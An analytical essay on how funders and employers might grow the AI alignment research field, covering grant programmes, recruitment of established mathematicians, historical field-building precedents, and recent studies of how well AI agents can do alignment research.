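Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy funded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, announced $10m for 27 safety projects in February 2025. The recipients included Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter, eminent computer scientists who already worked on AI safety and now advise the Alignment Project. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds mathematical work on safe AI. Its *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists Murfet and Vanessa Kosoy among the recipients, and both had already started research directions. Coefficient Giving let outsiders apply to its 2025 call, but it mostly requested familiar kinds of experiment.

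Open calls therefore tend to fund scientists who have already moved into AI safety as well as those who might. Paying Kosoy to continue may be a better use of money than persuading a stranger, but a programme that does both can show how many scientists it drew in only if it separately reports how many grantees had never published on AI safety.

OpenAI made a more explicit attempt to attract newcomers. In December 2023 it partnered with Eric Schmidt to offer $10m in Superalignment Fast Grants for work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Academics and non-profits could apply for $100,000 to $2m, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. OpenAI said applicants needed no experience in alignment.

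Applications closed in February 2024. In May the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and the company dissolved the team. OpenAI still funded university researchers, some of whom acknowledged the grants in later papers on oversight and interpretability. But anyone who had entered the field hoping to work with that team or apply again lost both chances within a few months.

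### Offers to famous mathematicians

Myers's results suggest that a mathematician would care more about how close a problem is to her own work than about salary, which people who want to hire Terence Tao for alignment usually treat as the main obstacle. Silverstein, Bergemann and Morris brought methods they had spent years developing. A general invitation to solve alignment doesn't give a mathematician such a starting point, however large the fee.

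In 2023, the Alignment Research Center offered $5,000 prizes for solving precise problems about filling in the missing entries of a matrix. The problems had come up in its attempts to explain the behaviour of neural networks, and someone could solve them without reading anything about AI risk. Such prizes make good use of a mathematician's time, but the Center had already done the original part of the research by turning a vague worry into problems that could be solved.

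A famous mathematician who charged $1m for a year would cost about as much as 1.7 average grants from the Alignment Project. She would be better value if she were more than 1.7 times as likely as an ordinary grantee to open a new research direction. That seems plausible for someone of Terence Tao's ability who had become interested in AI safety. Her reputation might also persuade students and colleagues to take the subject seriously. A funder could pay her for a week of conversations to find out whether she was interested before offering a year.

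### Fields that philanthropists helped to start

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked at how other young fields grew, including bioethics, geriatrics and molecular nanotechnology. He found that funders had tried most of the obvious methods, such as fellowships, conferences, professorships and research centres, and that these often worked. He also found that the share of growth that came from deliberate efforts rather than outside events varied greatly between fields.

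Bioethics is the most encouraging example of recruiting established scholars. In 1971 the Kennedy family's foundation funded an ethics institute at Georgetown University that brought philosophers and theologians together with doctors. Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher, and James Childress, a scholar of religious ethics, wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979) there. Its four principles became a standard way for doctors to think about hard cases. The timing was lucky, because new medical technology and scandals over experiments on patients had created a demand for such work.

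Funding for training can fail to draw people into a field that pays poorly, as it did in American geriatrics. Foundations spent heavily on training doctors in the specialty, yet the number of certified geriatricians fell by roughly a quarter after 2000, while the population aged. Geriatricians train for longer than general physicians and often earn less. Training grants made it easier to enter the specialty but did little to raise doctors' pay afterwards.

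Molecular nanotechnology is the most worrying precedent for AI safety. In the 1980s Eric Drexler popularised the idea of tiny machines that could build things atom by atom. The American government began a large nanotechnology programme in 2000, but established chemists and materials scientists, many of whom considered Drexler's machines impossible, used most of the money for other work at very small scales. The term "nanotechnology" now covers a large and productive science, but the programme did little for the research that had made the term famous.

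The same could happen to alignment if outsiders describe their existing work in the language of the latest funding call. In 2031, AISI could check this by using Myers's measure of similarity to compare its 60 grantees' current papers with their papers from before 2025. It could do the same for the 41 shortlisted applicants it turned down. If the grantees have moved no further towards alignment than the rejected applicants, the grants paid for research without creating lasting alignment researchers.

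## Does the field need more original researchers, now that AI systems do more of the research?

Fellowships, long grants and offers to professors can be a good way to buy originality only if the field is short of original researchers. Most employers in AI safety have said they would rather hire people other than original researchers. The table gives the priorities that yams and colleagues drew from their interviews in early 2024.

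| Employer or funder | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical groups with fewer than ten staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical groups with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

Academics also mainly wanted Iterators, though they valued Connectors more than companies or small groups did. So many aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes that MATS thought the field might be attracting too many inexperienced ones. Some growing organisations wanted managers with a strong research vision, but noticed that people with vision tended to be worse at compromise, so they chose to hire for people skills and leave the vision to their existing leaders.

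In late 2025 employers told MATS Research that they still strongly preferred Iterators. But most technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more daily experimental work. Organisations also expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. John Teichman, who did the interviews, said AI companies were starting to look for people who were both Connectors and Iterators, or at least Iterators with exceptional research taste.

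The people who made these forecasts were still hiring Iterators. Interviewees in 2024 disagreed about what the field would need later, and MATS has not formally checked how well that year's findings held up. The two sets of interviews are also hard to compare because MATS narrowed its definition of a Connector between them.

### Why employers and the field may want different people

An employer pays the whole cost of a new researcher but gets only part of the benefit if other organisations take up her ideas. Suppose a group can hire an Iterator, who will do three years of useful work, or a Connector, who over the same period has a 5% chance of opening a new research direction and will otherwise produce nothing. If the Connector succeeds, 50 people, including five at the group that hired her, will work on her direction for five years.

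The value of the new direction depends on how much more useful those people's work will be than what they would have done otherwise. If it is twice as useful, hiring the Connector gives the field the equivalent of 12.5 years of work on average, about four times what it would gain from the Iterator. Her employer gains only 1.25 years, less than half of what it would gain from the Iterator. The Connector is the better choice for the field if her direction makes people's work at least 24% more useful, but she is the better choice for her employer only if it makes their work at least 240% more useful.

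If AI agents can already do two of the three years of work the Iterator would have added, he contributes only one, and both thresholds fall, to 8% and 80%. Employers would then want Connectors more than before, as employers predicted, but still less than the field should. MATS Research also suspects that training people to set agendas is worth more to the field than training people to work on existing ones.

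However, new directions may add little when existing ones are good and largely unexplored. The member of the MATS team who compared AI safety to physics just after a breakthrough leaned towards this view, partly because the field was growing fast and many people had already contributed something useful. Even so, they expected five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector to achieve more together than 30 Iterators, and said the current priorities would not last forever.

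If the field mainly needs a lot of competent experimental work, AI agents may soon do much of it. How soon depends on which parts they can do.

### Agents with a score to improve

AI agents already do well when success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known failures of language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, and used the model's scores on several standard tests to choose its next method.

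For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own starting point.

Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct contest. The people got one attempt and saw no results to learn from. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 methods, whereas people submitted about four ideas per failure. If all 150 methods were equally good, luck alone would put the highest score about 2.6 standard deviations of measurement noise above the true value. The agents' methods did reduce the failures on a test they had never seen and on larger models, so the improvements were real.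 The study is much weaker evidence that the agents' ideas were better than those of people who could also run experiments.

The agents also did not need to be especially original. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on earlier research. Agents that explored more widely did not score higher. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a language model judged novel enough. The winning methods scored higher for novelty than the human ideas. In open-ended audits, however, one worked much better than the usual method and the other worked worse.

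People had also chosen the ten failures and built the tests. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare for anyone to have written a test. Nobody could have asked an agent to reduce emergent misalignment before Owain Evans's group noticed it. The study therefore supports employers' expectation that agents will take over much of an Iterator's work, but gives little reason to think that agents can discover new failures.

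### Agents with only a question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research without a score to improve. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent had up to six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections.

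The agents did all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own early ideas, but they handled problems with those hypotheses badly. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected all its ideas within 14 hours, mostly after small or artificial tests, and then argued that no method of the kind it was looking for could exist. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended accepting their papers. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, even though they had enough time and money left to start again.

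These agents and those in the study by Chen and colleagues all used Claude Opus 4.8, so the kind of task probably explains much of the difference. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in similar ways.

This complicates the forecast that AI will replace Iterators and leave Connectors in demand. *TastyBench*, a project to measure research taste in language models, separates strategic taste (choosing what to work on) from tactical taste (choosing how to go about it). These agents failed for lack of tactical judgement, even though people had already made the strategic choice for them. Experienced Iterators have a lot of that judgement, so their skills may stay valuable longer than those of juniors who mainly write code and run experiments.

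Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI system had written what they were reading. They might also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon start improving itself uncontrollably. More capable models have appeared since the study.

### What agents propose for themselves

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested some of those newer models in October 2026. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed small experiments that might show whether a larger study was worthwhile. Other agents ran the experiments, and three models judged the results. Of 415 proposals, 194 were sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

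About 5% of the proposals opened a direction that the paper had only suggested. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced 17 of these 19 proposals, so the ability may be improving in the best models. But Kanke's standard for a new direction is much lower than finding a question that occupies several people for years. There was also no human comparison group, and models may rate other models' ideas too highly.

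Agents can make up for a low success rate by producing many proposals, provided someone can pick out the good ones. Kanke asked each agent to rank its five experiments before anyone ran them, and found no evidence that the top-ranked experiment was better than the one the agent had written down first.

Producing more proposals also helps less if they are all alike. For one of the seven papers, the four larger models proposed the same experiment first every time, whether they worked alone or as a team. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compared 11,683 published papers with ideas that models generated from the same earlier literature, and found a similar narrowness. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were attempts to connect separate strands of research, compared with 12% of the human ideas.

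In *IdeaTaste* (2026), groups of agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals, but these fell well short of matching the choices of human research communities. Making a group up to 17 times larger did not close the gap. In both studies the human ideas came from finished papers, which people had revised and reviewers had selected, so the comparison may exaggerate how much better people are at having ideas. It still suggests that many copies of one model are a poor substitute for the same number of researchers with different backgrounds.

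Ideas can also look better before anyone tries them. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, written by either an expert or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. Before this work, reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.4 out of ten and the experts' 4.6. Afterwards, the averages were 3.4 and 4.0. The final difference could be due to chance, but the much larger fall in the AI's scores than in the experts' is unlikely to be.

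In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent that chose its own questions completed five papers, which AI reviewers rated low on novelty and generality. AI companies do not yet seem to trust agents to choose research questions. Kanke cites METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, which assessed four leading companies and found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas.

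### Whether people will keep the advantage

AFFINE, whose seminar asked participants to study alignment without producing results, expects the advantage to last. Its organisers think AI will improve fastest at what they call "in-frame" research, where someone has already stated the problem clearly and people can check the answer. They quote Abram Demski, an alignment researcher and AFFINE mentor, who felt that Claude 4.8 had passed a tipping point in helping him make progress. But they think nobody has yet stated the core problems of alignment well enough to hand them to AI, so people will still have to find the right questions. They also think people will struggle to judge an AI system's answers if they could not have done the work themselves.

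AFFINE trains people to find such questions, so the argument supports its own programme. Still, the argument fits the gap between agents that had a score to improve and agents that had only a question. Developers could narrow that gap, though, by training models to judge research.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) used feedback from the scientific community to train one model to judge ideas and another to propose them. The second model proposed ideas with higher potential impact than the comparison models did. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan's *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) used citations as the training signal and also raised the estimated impact of a model's ideas. These gains are in predicted impact, and the fall in scores that Si and colleagues observed is a reason to be cautious.

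Training a model on citations may also lead it to undervalue unusually novel papers, which often take years to be cited. A model that learns from what a field already rewards could become very good at predicting the field's fashions. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers work on the wrong problems, so he would probably say such a model had learned bad taste. AI safety has few successes to learn from, and the eight directions described earlier would make a tiny training set. Still, a model could learn general habits of good research from older sciences, as people who move into AI safety do.

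*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the most direct test so far, asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the test kept only the judgements they felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 chose that answer 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the model may have done little better than guessing.

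One reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that the model did very little reasoning and could not search the web. More effort might improve both scores. But even a perfect score would only mean that a model's choices matched these researchers' preferences. If Yudkowsky is right that most of the field can't recognise good alignment work, such a model couldn't either.

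### Training time and the pace of automation

Researchers, especially Connectors, take years to develop. Employers expect demand for Connectors to rise before the end of 2027, and demand for junior technical work to fall between late 2027 and late 2030. Someone who starts now and needs five to eight years would be ready between 2031 and 2034, after the period in which employers expect demand for Connectors to rise. By then, AI systems might be able to choose research directions too.

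A simple model shows how much training time matters. Suppose AI systems have a fixed chance *q* each year of overtaking people at opening new research directions, and a researcher needs *T* years of training. Ignoring retirement, she can expect (1 − *q*)^(*T* + 1) / *q* useful years after training.

| Chance each year that AI overtakes people | Useful years if she needs two years' training | If she needs five | If she needs eight |
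|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 | 15 | 13 |
| 15% | 4.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.1 | less than 0.1 |

If automation is slow, a funder loses little by paying for a long education. If it is fast, an eight-year programme is almost worthless, and even a two-year one gives the field only six months of original work on average. A funder who is unsure should therefore put more money into people who are nearly ready, such as mathematicians whose methods already fit a safety problem, or safety researchers who have an idea but no time to pursue it. Each of their useful years may also be worth more than before, because agents can run many of the experiments a new idea needs.

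Automation may also make original researchers harder to train. Iterators develop taste by running many experiments, and employers expect to hire fewer juniors to run them. Employers also told MATS Research that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools because they can tell when the code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it. If juniors no longer do the work that taught their seniors to notice such mistakes, fewer may develop good ideas of their own.

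Agents could instead help juniors learn. A junior with several agents might test as many hypotheses in a month as she once could in a year. She would probably learn little if she only read the agents' summaries, but she might learn a great deal if she predicted each result and worked out why she had been wrong. MATS could test this by asking some fellows to record such predictions and letting others use agents as they like, then comparing how well the two groups predict the results of experiments they have not seen.
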